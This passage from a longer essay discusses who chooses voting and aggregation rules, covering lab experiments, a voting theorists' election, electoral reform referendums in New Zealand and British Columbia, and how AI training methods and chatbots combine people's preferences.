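A rule-picking rule with a fixed list of candidate rules also turns every profile into a single ranking, so it is itself an aggregation rule. Somebody therefore has to choose the method, the list and the measure of disagreement, and the regress continues. Even so, in slides for a 2026 conference, Berker and colleagues suggest using the method to lock in a rule for future votes, which would make it harder for someone in power to change the rule when it suits them.

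### Giving reasons

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), the political scientists John Patty and Maggie Penn argue that governing requires trade-offs between conflicting goals, and that a legitimate government has to explain the trade-offs it makes. They claim that a group can always explain at least one of its possible choices in this way, but not all of them.

The book's chapter *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* applies this to the dispute between Riker, who thought election results meaningless, and critics who replied that the impossibility theorems have little to do with real politics. Patty and Penn reject both positions. They think the theorems apply whenever people have to reconcile competing criteria, whether in an election, a court or an agency. In their view, this need makes democratic institutions necessary, since there would be nothing to explain if people's goals never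 conflicted.

The committee of three shows what an explanation might look like. Suppose it picks A. It can reject B because a majority prefers A to B. Supporters of C can object that a majority prefers C to A, but the committee can answer that a majority also prefers B to C, and it has already rejected B. This answer won't please C's supporters, but it does respond to their objection. The moderator who got D elected by arranging the order of the votes can't give a similar explanation. D beat C, but a majority also prefers B to C, and every voter prefers B to D.

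Reasons of this kind rule out some decisions but don't determine a single one, since the committee could defend B or C in the same way as A. Similarly, supporters of Borda and of Condorcet methods have both made good arguments, so whoever gives reasons for a rule still has some freedom over which one to defend.

People can also ask for a reason behind every reason, so reasons can regress too. This regress often ends without a vote, because people stop asking when they are satisfied or run out of objections. If they aren't satisfied, the group still has to decide, and whoever closes the discussion needs a rule for doing so. So giving reasons can't replace a starting rule, but it can give people grounds to accept one that nobody chose. The club could choose between Borda and plurality by majority vote because it has always voted that way. It could tell the member who objects that majority voting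 counts everyone equally and that she can raise the matter again next year. She may have a better argument, and the club's answer is much stronger if she gets a real chance to make it.

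## What happens when citizens or experts are asked to pick the rule?

A club that offers its members a real chance to change the voting rule still has to find out what they want. Economists have studied how ordinary people settle other people's disagreements, and a group of voting theorists once held an election among voting rules. New Zealand and the Canadian province of British Columbia have let citizens vote on how to elect their parliaments.

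### Choosing for five strangers

Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, had 405 Swiss students in Zurich make decisions for groups of five online workers, who had to divide up five tasks such as labelling images and transcribing audio. Each student saw how every worker ranked three ways of dividing the tasks, then chose one. The student couldn't see who would get which task, and so couldn't overrule a preference because it seemed foolish. Any of the decisions might affect a real group.

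In one case, three workers ranked the options B, A, C, one ranked them A, B, C, and one ranked them A, C, B. A majority put B first, but one worker put it last. No worker put A last, and 63% of the students chose it.

Ambuehl and Bernheim collected 17 such choices from each student and looked among 22 candidate rules for the one that fitted them best. Most of these were scoring rules. With three options, a first place is worth 1 point, a last place 0, and a middle place some number $s$ from 0 to 1. Plurality sets $s = 0$ and Borda sets $s = 1/2$. Antiplurality, also called veto, sets $s = 1$, so only last places matter. In the case above, A scores $2 + 3s$ and B scores $3 + s$, so A wins if $s$ is greater than 1/2.

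The choices of 62.5% of the students best fitted a rule with $s$ above 1/2, meaning that these students cared more about sparing someone a last choice than about giving someone a first choice. Plurality fitted 1% of the students, and fewer than 5% acted like supporters of Condorcet, or 10.6% if every possible Condorcet method is included. The fit was good, since 42% of the students matched their assigned rule in all 17 cases.

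The students still disagreed a good deal. When four workers ranked the options C, B, A and the fifth ranked them A, B, C, 70% of the students chose C, the first choice of those four, and 29% chose B, everyone's second choice.

Few of the students respected Arrow's independence condition. Ambuehl and Bernheim repeated the case with C no longer available, so that the students could choose only A or B. When the students could still see where the workers had ranked C, 57% chose A. When they couldn't, 99% chose B. The students probably saw C as a bad option and inferred that a worker who ranked B even lower strongly disliked B. Mackie's complaint about the word "irrelevant" evidently matches how many people think.

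The results were much the same for samples of 805 Americans and 712 Swedes, who decided which charity would get a donation, and were broadly similar to the students' results. About 80% of the Americans and Swedes also said that a candidate whom nobody loves or hates represents the will of the citizens better than a polarising one.

This is useful evidence about public values. A designer who assumes that people want the majority's favourite to win is probably wrong about most of them, at least when they have no stake in the result. But the students chose outcomes and were not asked to endorse a rule. Only 2% of those tested on the theory could name the Borda rule from a description. The experiment also deliberately left out manipulation, so a student whose choices fit Borda might reject the rule after learning how easily voters can manipulate it. Ambuehl and Bernheim add in the revised version,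 *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (*American Economic Review*, 2026), that the principles that make manipulation difficult tend to produce outcomes people dislike.

The experiment doesn't give a designer the right to impose the students' favourite rule either. Students in Zurich can't consent on behalf of voters elsewhere, and they didn't agree on one rule. A designer who picked the most common one would be applying plurality to the students' choices, although almost none of them used plurality.

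### An election between voting rules

Voting theorists know what the rules imply, so their opinions are about the rules themselves. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier 2011) describes how a group of them ended a workshop in Normandy in the summer of 2010 by voting on the best rule for electing the mayor of "your town". Participants listed 18 rules, and 22 people voted, with one abstention. They used approval voting, so each could support as many rules as they liked.

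| Rule | How it picks a winner, if not described earlier | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | | 15 |
| Instant runoff | | 10 |
| Copeland | | 9 |
| Kemeny | Finds the ranking that agrees most with voters' pairwise preferences and elects whoever is top | 8 |
| Two-round runoff | | 6 |
| Coombs | | 6 |
| Simpson | Elects the candidate whose worst one-on-one result is least bad | 5 |
| Majority judgement | Voters grade the candidates, and the highest median grade wins | 5 |
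| Borda | | 4 |
| Black | Elects the Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none | 3 |
| Range voting | Voters score the candidates, and the highest average wins | 2 |
| Nanson | Eliminates candidates in rounds by their Borda scores | 2 |
| Leximin | Elects the candidate whose lowest evaluation is highest | 1 |
| Top cycle | Narrows the field using one-on-one majorities | 1 |
| Uncovered set | Narrows the field using one-on-one majorities | 1 |
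| Fishburn | Narrows the field using one-on-one majorities | 0 |
| Untrapped set | Narrows the field using one-on-one majorities | 0 |
| Plurality | | 0 |

Approval voting's win is suspicious because the election was itself held by approval voting. William Zwicker, who suggested using it for the election, expected the others to reject the proposal and called it a "conversational grenade", but nobody objected. Another participant, Nicolaus Tideman, thought approval voting was a reasonable way to measure support for the rules but wouldn't have used it to decide which was best. For that he wanted more time and a ballot on which people ranked the options.

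The approval ballots didn't record which rule each voter liked best. Hannu Nurmi approved of approval voting although he liked three other rules better, and Laslier approved of it although range voting was his favourite. Under plurality, both would presumably have voted for something else. Laslier counted the same approval ballots in several other ways and got much the same ranking, but that doesn't show what a different kind of ballot would have produced.

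The overlaps between ballots allow a rough test of whether the voting method decided the result. Eight people approved of approval voting but not of instant runoff, three did the opposite, and the other eleven approved of both or neither. If everyone voted sincerely, instant runoff could have won a one-on-one vote only if at least nine of those eleven preferred it. The method may have favored approval voting, but approval voting would probably have beaten its closest rival anyway.

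Plurality received no approvals, but it might not have finished last if the voters had ranked all 18 rules. Zwicker approved many rules partly to make plurality look bad. Dan Felsenthal, who wants a Condorcet winner elected whenever there is one, did not approve plurality either, but his full ranking put it 14th, ahead of approval voting at 16th.

The participants' explanations show that their expertise settled little. Felsenthal and Moshé Machover approved only Copeland and Kemeny. Machover did so because he thinks majority rule should govern the choice of procedure, which assumes an answer to the regress. Laslier rejects the Condorcet principle because he thinks a strong preference held by 49% should outweigh a slight preference held by 51%. The participants also weren't all answering the same question, since some had a large electorate in mind and others a city council.

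None of the theorists nominated antiplurality or a rule very close to it, although such rules matched the views of many of the Zurich students. The theorists had good reason to be wary, since voters in a real election can rank a strong rival last to hurt its chances. But a town that chose only from the theorists' nominations would never have considered the kind of rule many laypeople seem to want.

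### New Zealand, 1992 and 1993

New Zealand used to elect its parliament by plurality in single-member districts, a system known there as first past the post. In 1978 and 1981, Labour won more votes than the National Party but fewer seats. A Labour government set up a Royal Commission on the electoral system in 1985.

The commission recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP). People vote once for a local member and once for a party, and extra party seats bring each party's total close to its share of the party vote. According to the ACE Project, the commission preferred MMP to the single transferable vote (STV) because MMP kept single-member districts and was likely to be more proportional. Under STV, voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members, and votes that a candidate can't use go to the voters' next choices. The commission also wanted a referendum.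 A parliamentary committee disagreed with the commission's recommendations, but public pressure continued, and during the 1990 election campaign National promised a referendum.

In September 1992 New Zealand's National government held a non-binding referendum that asked voters whether to change the electoral system and which of four alternatives they would prefer. The Royal Commission had discussed all four. The Electoral Commission's *A Royal Commission and two referendums* reports that 84.7% voted for change and 70.5% chose MMP, against 17.4% for STV, 6.6% for preferential voting (instant runoff in single-member districts) and 5.5% for a supplementary member system, which adds some party seats but is much less proportional.

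New Zealand then held a binding vote between MMP and first past the post at the 1993 general election. MMP won by 53.9% to 46.1% (Te Ara, *The 1992 referendum*), and the country first used it in 1996.

Higher turnout explains much of the apparent collapse in support for reform over the fourteen months between the two votes. Turnout rose from 55% in 1992 to 85% in 1993. About 47% of the electorate voted for change in 1992, and about 46% voted for MMP in 1993, while the share that voted against reform rose from about 8% to 39%. The supporters may not have been the same people both times, but the figures suggest that most opponents of reform did not vote in 1992.

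The votes were ordered like an agenda a committee chair might set, with four reforms competing first and the winner then facing the status quo. The order probably didn't matter here. MMP won more than half the votes against the other three reforms combined, so it would also have beaten each of them separately, and it then beat first past the post. If opinion about the alternatives stayed roughly the same between the two votes, MMP was the Condorcet winner.

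Politicians had more influence over what MMP would mean. *The 1993 referendum* describes how Parliament passed a complete new Electoral Act before the vote, to take effect automatically if a majority voted for change. This protected voters against a government losing interest after the election. But the act also enlarged Parliament from 99 members to 120, and people who wanted MMP without more politicians couldn't vote for that.

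### British Columbia, 2004 and 2005

British Columbia had similar reasons to reconsider plurality. In 1996 the provincial Liberals won the most votes but lost the election. In 2001 they won 77 of the 79 seats with 57.6% of the vote. Their leader, Gordon Campbell, had promised to let citizens review the system, and his government set up a Citizens' Assembly with 160 members and a chair. Organisers chose a man and a woman from each district by lot and added two Indigenous members. They drew the names from people who had responded to an invitation, so the members were probably more interested in politics than their neighbours.

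The assembly spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems, holding public hearings and debating. Members preferred STV to MMP by 123 votes to 31. They then rejected the existing system by 142 to 11, and recommended their version of STV by 146 to 7.

The members had a much larger role than New Zealand's voters, because they could work out their own proposal in detail. But the government let the assembly recommend only one system and didn't let it enlarge the legislature. The limit on size counted against MMP, because any party seats would have had to replace local ones, making the remaining districts bigger. Rural members were already worried about the size of their districts.

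The province's politicians also set the terms of the May 2005 referendum. STV needed 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in at least 60% of the districts (48 of 79). It won a majority in 77 districts but only 57.7% of the total vote, so the province kept plurality.

The alternative fell short of a 60% threshold that the citizens who designed it had no say in setting. The Liberals had won all but two of the seats in the legislature with almost exactly the same share of the vote as the alternative received. A defender of the threshold can reply that governing for four years is different from changing how all later governments are elected, and that a rule that needs broad support is harder for a temporary majority to exploit. This is a good argument for requiring some supermajority, but a weaker one for protecting the existing system in particular, since nobody had ever required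 plurality to win 60% of a vote.

| | New Zealand, 1993 | British Columbia, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed the proposal | A Royal Commission, then Parliament | A Citizens' Assembly, within the government's limits |
| Who set the threshold | Parliament | The province's politicians |
| Support required | More than 50% | 60%, and a majority in 60% of districts |
| Support for change | 53.9% | 57.7% |
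| Result | Change | No change |

If the two places had swapped thresholds, New Zealand would have kept first past the post and British Columbia would have adopted STV. This assumes people would have voted the same way, which is plausible because few are likely to choose a side based on the threshold.

The wording may have mattered too. In 2005 voters answered yes or no to STV, which the ballot described as the Citizens' Assembly's recommendation. In 2009 they chose between STV and the existing system, and only 39.1% chose STV. The wording can't explain the whole drop, because by 2009 the assembly had faded from memory, both campaigns had public money, and voters could see maps of the large new districts.

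### Do voters know enough?

Many people who vote on electoral systems may know little about them. The Independent's *Kiwis reject 'first past post' voting* reports that opinion polls before New Zealand's 1992 referendum found voters "totally confused" about the four alternatives. According to the article, the confusion had cleared in the last few days before the vote, but a large majority for MMP doesn't show how well people understood it. If people don't understand the rule they are approving, a designer who cites their consent has a weaker answer to someone who loses under it.

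The assembly is the best evidence that ordinary people can overcome this ignorance if they are given the time. Its members weren't experts when they started, but after months of teaching and discussion they could compare systems by how well each provided proportional results, local representation and choice for voters. Their near-unanimity doesn't prove they were right, since they all heard the same teachers and worked under the same limits.

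Voters who can't spend a year studying voting systems can rely on people who have. Some British Columbians may have voted for STV because they trusted the assembly, whose members were people like themselves. New Zealanders may have relied on the Royal Commission too, which would help explain why confused voters agreed so strongly on the system it had recommended. Following a trusted adviser is a sensible way to vote on a technical question, but it gives considerable power to whoever appoints the commission or decides what the assembly may discuss.

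Voters may also judge a rule by whether it helps their side, as the parties that design electoral systems often do. *New Zealanders Choose PR*, published by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for proportional representation, reports that New Zealand's smaller parties backed MMP enthusiastically and Māori voters supported it by two to one. Both groups could hope to gain seats. But a minority can publicly defend wanting a fairer share of seats, even if that share also serves its interests.

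Party advantage doesn't fully explain how people vote on electoral rules. Analysts quoted in The Independent read New Zealand's 1992 vote as a condemnation of both main parties, which suggests many people were voting against politicians in general. In British Columbia, STV won majorities in nearly every district, including strongholds of both large parties, although it threatened the advantage each could expect from plurality. District totals can't show why individuals voted as they did, but these totals would be surprising if people had simply followed their party's interest.

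Voters can learn some of what they don't know about a voting rule by using it. New Zealanders voted on MMP again in 2011, after five elections under it, and 57.8% chose to keep it, according to Te Ara's *Results of the 1992 and 2011 indicative referendums*. They knew far more about the system than the people who had adopted it, though some may have preferred it only because they were used to it. Their majority would have been too small to meet British Columbia's threshold.

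## Who chooses the rule when an AI system combines people's preferences?

New Zealanders and British Columbians at least knew they were voting on a voting rule. People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or are paid to rate its answers, rarely know that anyone has chosen a rule for combining their preferences with other people's, and sometimes the developers don't realise they have chosen one.

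A popular idea in AI ethics is that a system should act on society's values instead of its programmers'. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an extremely powerful AI would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is. Other researchers want systems to learn ethics from the people around them, roughly as children do. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that both proposals are forms of social choice, so both need a procedure for turning many people's views into one.

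### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum argues that before such a system can learn anything, its designers have to decide whose views count (standing), how the system identifies those views (measurement), and how it combines them (aggregation).

If a self-driving car learns how to drive from its passengers, its designer has given everyone else no standing. This matters because the passengers may want to travel fast, while almost everyone else would benefit if the car drove slowly and used less energy.

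How preferences are measured can matter just as much. Suppose the passenger is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will learn to speed, while one that asks her how people should drive will learn to slow down. Someone could defend either method as the way to find her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies that measured how people weigh the future against the present. The estimated discount rates ran from −6% a year, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. Much of the spread seems to come from differences in how researchers measured the rates.

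Baum's example of aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Those who talked to it most had the most influence, and they soon taught it to be obscene. Counting each person once might have worked better.

Designers can't avoid these decisions by having the AI survey people about whose views should count, because it would first need a list of people to survey. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in countries such as the United States depended on a vote by men. Yudkowsky's proposal has the same problem, because somebody has to decide whether the AI should imagine each person reflecting alone or everyone deliberating together, and for how long.

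Baum concludes, rightly it seems, that designers who turn to social choice to avoid thinking about ethics will have to think about it anyway. He also thinks the argument from fairness, that people should have a say in what affects them, gives only weak support to social choice, since designers still impose their views on the three preliminary questions. This is too harsh, because the people who drafted Alaska's voting system chose the rule without choosing Peltola as the winner. A system that follows people's views can also change when they change their minds, which a system with a fixed ethical theory can't do.

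### Manipulating the inputs

Anyone who wants a particular result can try to influence these three decisions. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) lists ways to do it. Designers could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people the way politicians gerrymander districts. Because several ways of deciding who counts are ethically defensible, designers could also predict the result of each, pick the most convenient one, and defend it with good arguments, which would be harder to detect. The French parties that changed the electoral law in 1985 and 1986 did much the same.

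Outsiders could hack the system, put pressure on its designers, or change the society it measures, for example through disinformation or intimidation. In Baum's most extreme case, an AI follows the values of everyone currently alive, which gives a ruthless group a reason to kill people with different values. Past violence already affects any such count. Genocide left far fewer Indigenous people in the Americas, so counting only living people gives Indigenous people's values less weight than they would otherwise have had. If the values of AI systems also counted, someone could swing the result by copying the software.

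Baum defines manipulation so broadly that it includes teaching ethics, which also changes what people value. He accepts that some manipulation is good, so designers need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. They can't get this standard from society's combined values, because the manipulation changes those values. The designers therefore face another ethical choice they had hoped to leave to society.

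### Combining people without naming a rule

Baum wrote in 2024 that few AI systems used social choice and that most of those were for research. In a looser sense, social choice is common in AI, because developers often train chatbots on the judgments of people who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what social choice theorists have learned about this training.

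In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The method treats disagreement between annotators as random error around one shared standard. If the annotators really want different things, combining their choices into a single score still means settling their disagreement in some way.

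The usual reward model is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring response $y$ to response $z$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma(r(y) - r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most likely. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one:

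$$\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))] = \mathbb{E}_z[P(y \succ z)]$$

The right side is the probability that a random annotator prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn rival, which is $y$'s Borda score, rescaled. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so responses with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. The model therefore ranks responses as a Borda count would, although nobody chose that rule.

Suppose the five voters from earlier are annotators. Three rank the responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. On average, B beats the other two responses 70% of the time and A beats them 60% of the time, so B gets the highest reward even though a majority likes A best. If the developers compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

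The result depends on strong assumptions. It concerns a single prompt, and it assumes that the developers know what share of people prefers each response to every other and can give each response any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and score all responses with the same parameters, so raising one score can change others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simplified model of this kind can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

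Small technical decisions can also change the rule. Many developers reduce the answers for each pair to the majority's choice before they fit the model, which produces a Copeland ranking instead of a Borda one. In the example, A wins both of its one-on-one contests, so A becomes the winner even though the five people's preferences haven't changed. An engineer could easily see this step as cleaning the data and set policy by accident, as Boston's programmers did.

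Near-copies can have a similar effect. Suppose the chatbot writes B in four slightly different wordings, and annotators are evenly split between any two of them. Each version of B now beats the other responses 58% of the time on average, while A still averages 60%, so A moves into first place although no annotator has changed their mind. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, but somebody would then have to define resemblance.

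How much information developers collect also limits which rules they can use. If annotators split evenly between two responses, they may be indifferent and picking at random, or they may be bitterly divided. A developer who wanted to avoid answers that some people hate would need to distinguish these cases, which is impossible with one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions.

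The developer therefore has most of the power over the rule, because it selects the annotators, the responses they compare and how it processes their answers. It could deliberately choose a different rule, such as one that drops the single score and lets the chatbot vary its answers when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the responses were the three projects that divided the committee of three, the chatbot would give each one a third of the time.

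Designers can also preserve the disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish systems that present a range of views, systems that adopt a perspective on request, and systems whose answers match how common each view is in a population. None of these has to produce one best answer, but designers still have to say whose views they mean. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour a policy. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right but misrepresents both groups. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 met their requirement to specify both a goal of this kind and the actual population, country or subgroup that defined success.

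### When two users disagree

A chatbot may also have to choose a rule during a conversation. Suppose two friends rate two restaurants out of ten. They give the first 10 and 2, and the second 5 and 5. The first has the larger total, by 12 to 10, but the second has the higher minimum, by 5 to 2. The ratings alone don't determine whether the chatbot should maximise the total or protect the less satisfied friend.

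*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested how three language models handle the choice of a rule for combining people's preferences. Each of the 2,000 cases gave two users' ratings of five options. Half used random ratings and half used real film ratings. In 1,200 of the cases, the option with the largest total rating differed from the option with the highest minimum rating.

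Du gave every model three versions of every case, producing 18,000 responses. In the first version, the user asked for a recommendation without saying who should decide how to combine the ratings. In the second, the user told the model not to make that decision, and to check with the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, the user authorised the model to choose a reasonable approach. The table covers only the cases in which the two rules conflicted.

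| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option when the user didn't say who decides | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended one option when the user kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended one option when the user delegated the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picked the largest total after delegation, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
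| Picked the largest total after delegation, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The first row matters most, because few people who ask where to eat will think to mention aggregation rules. Unless the user raised the subject, the models nearly always went ahead and chose. The next two rows are less surprising, since they mainly show the models following instructions, which they did sensibly. When the user kept the choice, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked which one to use. When both users had the same favourite, the models usually just recommended it.

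The last two rows show that delegating the choice of rule to a model doesn't settle the result. In one case, the first user rated the options A to E at 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. GPT and Qwen recommended C, which has the largest total, while Claude recommended D, which both users rated 4. Arithmetic errors don't explain the difference, since all three models got every one of 1,500 test cases right when told which rule to apply. When Du repeated an identical request, the recommendation also changed in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

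This is a preprint by a single independent researcher. The scripted prompts make the problem unusually simple, since friends seldom give a chatbot two lists of numbers, and one person's 5 may not mean the same as another's. The people who rated the films weren't planning to watch them together. Du didn't test longer conversations or larger groups, and newer versions of the models may behave differently.

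Letting "the user" choose the rule also raises a problem. Du's example labels the two sets of ratings "You" and "Other", so one person seems to be giving instructions for both. That person rated C at 1 and D at 4. If the chatbot asks them which rule to use, they can get D by choosing the rule that maximizes the lowest rating, and nobody has asked the other person, who rated C at 9. Asking is better than choosing a rule silently, but the chatbot should ask both people, preferably before either knows which rule would help them.

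### Collective control during development

A chatbot's developer makes most of the important decisions before anyone uses it. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want the people affected to help make those decisions. Those people could first decide whether anyone should build a system for a particular use. They could then help choose the training data, the labels, the type of model, its objectives and the values it should follow, and decide whether the finished system is good enough to release.

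Different decisions may need different rules. Bachmann and colleagues, for example, suggest median-based procedures for numerical limits. Suppose five groups propose limits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 percentage points on the difference between a hiring system's rejection rates for men and women. The average is 6 and the median is 3. If the last group raises its proposal to 40, the average rises to 10 but the median stays at 3, so the group gains nothing by exaggerating.

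Bachmann and colleagues also suggest testing finished systems against axioms. They treat a system as a function $f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_n) = Y$ that takes a request $X$ and the preferences of $n$ stakeholders and produces an output $Y$. Some familiar axioms are too weak here. For example, a system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity, because it treats them all equally. A more useful test is to count how often people get a worse output because they stated their preferences.

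The proposal would give the public influence over decisions that companies now make privately, but it leaves the developer in a strong position. Bachmann and colleagues don't count the developer as a stakeholder, because developers "ultimately decide" what the function looks like. They warn that developers can use technical requirements as an excuse to disregard public opinion. Yet they also suggest letting people choose only among models powerful enough for the task, which would give control of the agenda to whoever judges which models are powerful enough.

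Somebody also has to decide how much weight each group gets. Bachmann and colleagues want this decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers, but they leave open who the stakeholders are and don't say who would appoint the council. Whoever appoints it could have the kind of power that British Columbia's politicians had over the Citizens' Assembly.

Collective control would also take a lot of work. Bachmann and colleagues think each use of a system needs its own authorisation, and a general-purpose chatbot has a huge number of uses. Most people would take part in very few of these decisions, which would leave the rest to organised groups with time and expertise. Collective control is probably more realistic for a few high-stakes uses, such as screening job applicants, than for everything a chatbot does.

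### Moral and social aggregation

All of these procedures combine the views of different people. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call this social aggregation. They contrast it with moral aggregation, which combines the considerations for and against an action within a single judgment. (This is Kevin Baum, who also co-wrote the comparison of expert and democratic approaches discussed earlier.)

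One example is a system that has to decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child, which is a reason to remove it. It is also an important historical document and in the public domain, which are two reasons to leave it up. If the system counts the reasons on each side, it leaves the post up by two to one. But if a single serious objection rules an option out, the system can neither remove the post nor leave it up, because there is an objection to each. So designers need an aggregation rule even if they consult nobody.

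Baum and Slavkovik argue that using social aggregation to decide what the system should do "merely relocates" the moral choice, since designers still have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Designers also have to decide what to ask. Suppose three reviewers agree that the system should remove the photograph only if it violates the subject's dignity and its historical value doesn't justify showing it, but disagree about whether the photograph meets these conditions.

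| | Does it violate her dignity? | Does history fail to justify showing it? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The photograph stays up if the reviewers vote on the final decision, but comes down if they vote on each condition and the system derives the decision from those votes. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and it can arise on any court with several judges. Whoever chooses between the two voting methods therefore decides what happens to the photograph.

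In moral aggregation, the designers choose the considerations and their weights. In social aggregation, the people consulted can affect the verdict, but the organiser chooses the participants, the questions and the rule. The word "merely" understates this difference, because moving a decision to people with a better claim to make it can be an improvement. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, but they ask designers to state their assumptions and let others challenge and revise them.

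They also think some decisions shouldn't go to a group at all. Following Amartya Sen, who argued that certain matters belong to the individual, they give the example of someone who wants their own phone to block nude images. There is no need to average this person's view with anyone else's. Leaving such choices to individuals reduces the number of decisions that need an aggregation rule, but somebody still has to decide which choices are personal. The speed of a self-driving car might look like its owner's choice, but it also affects the people who breathe the car's exhaust.
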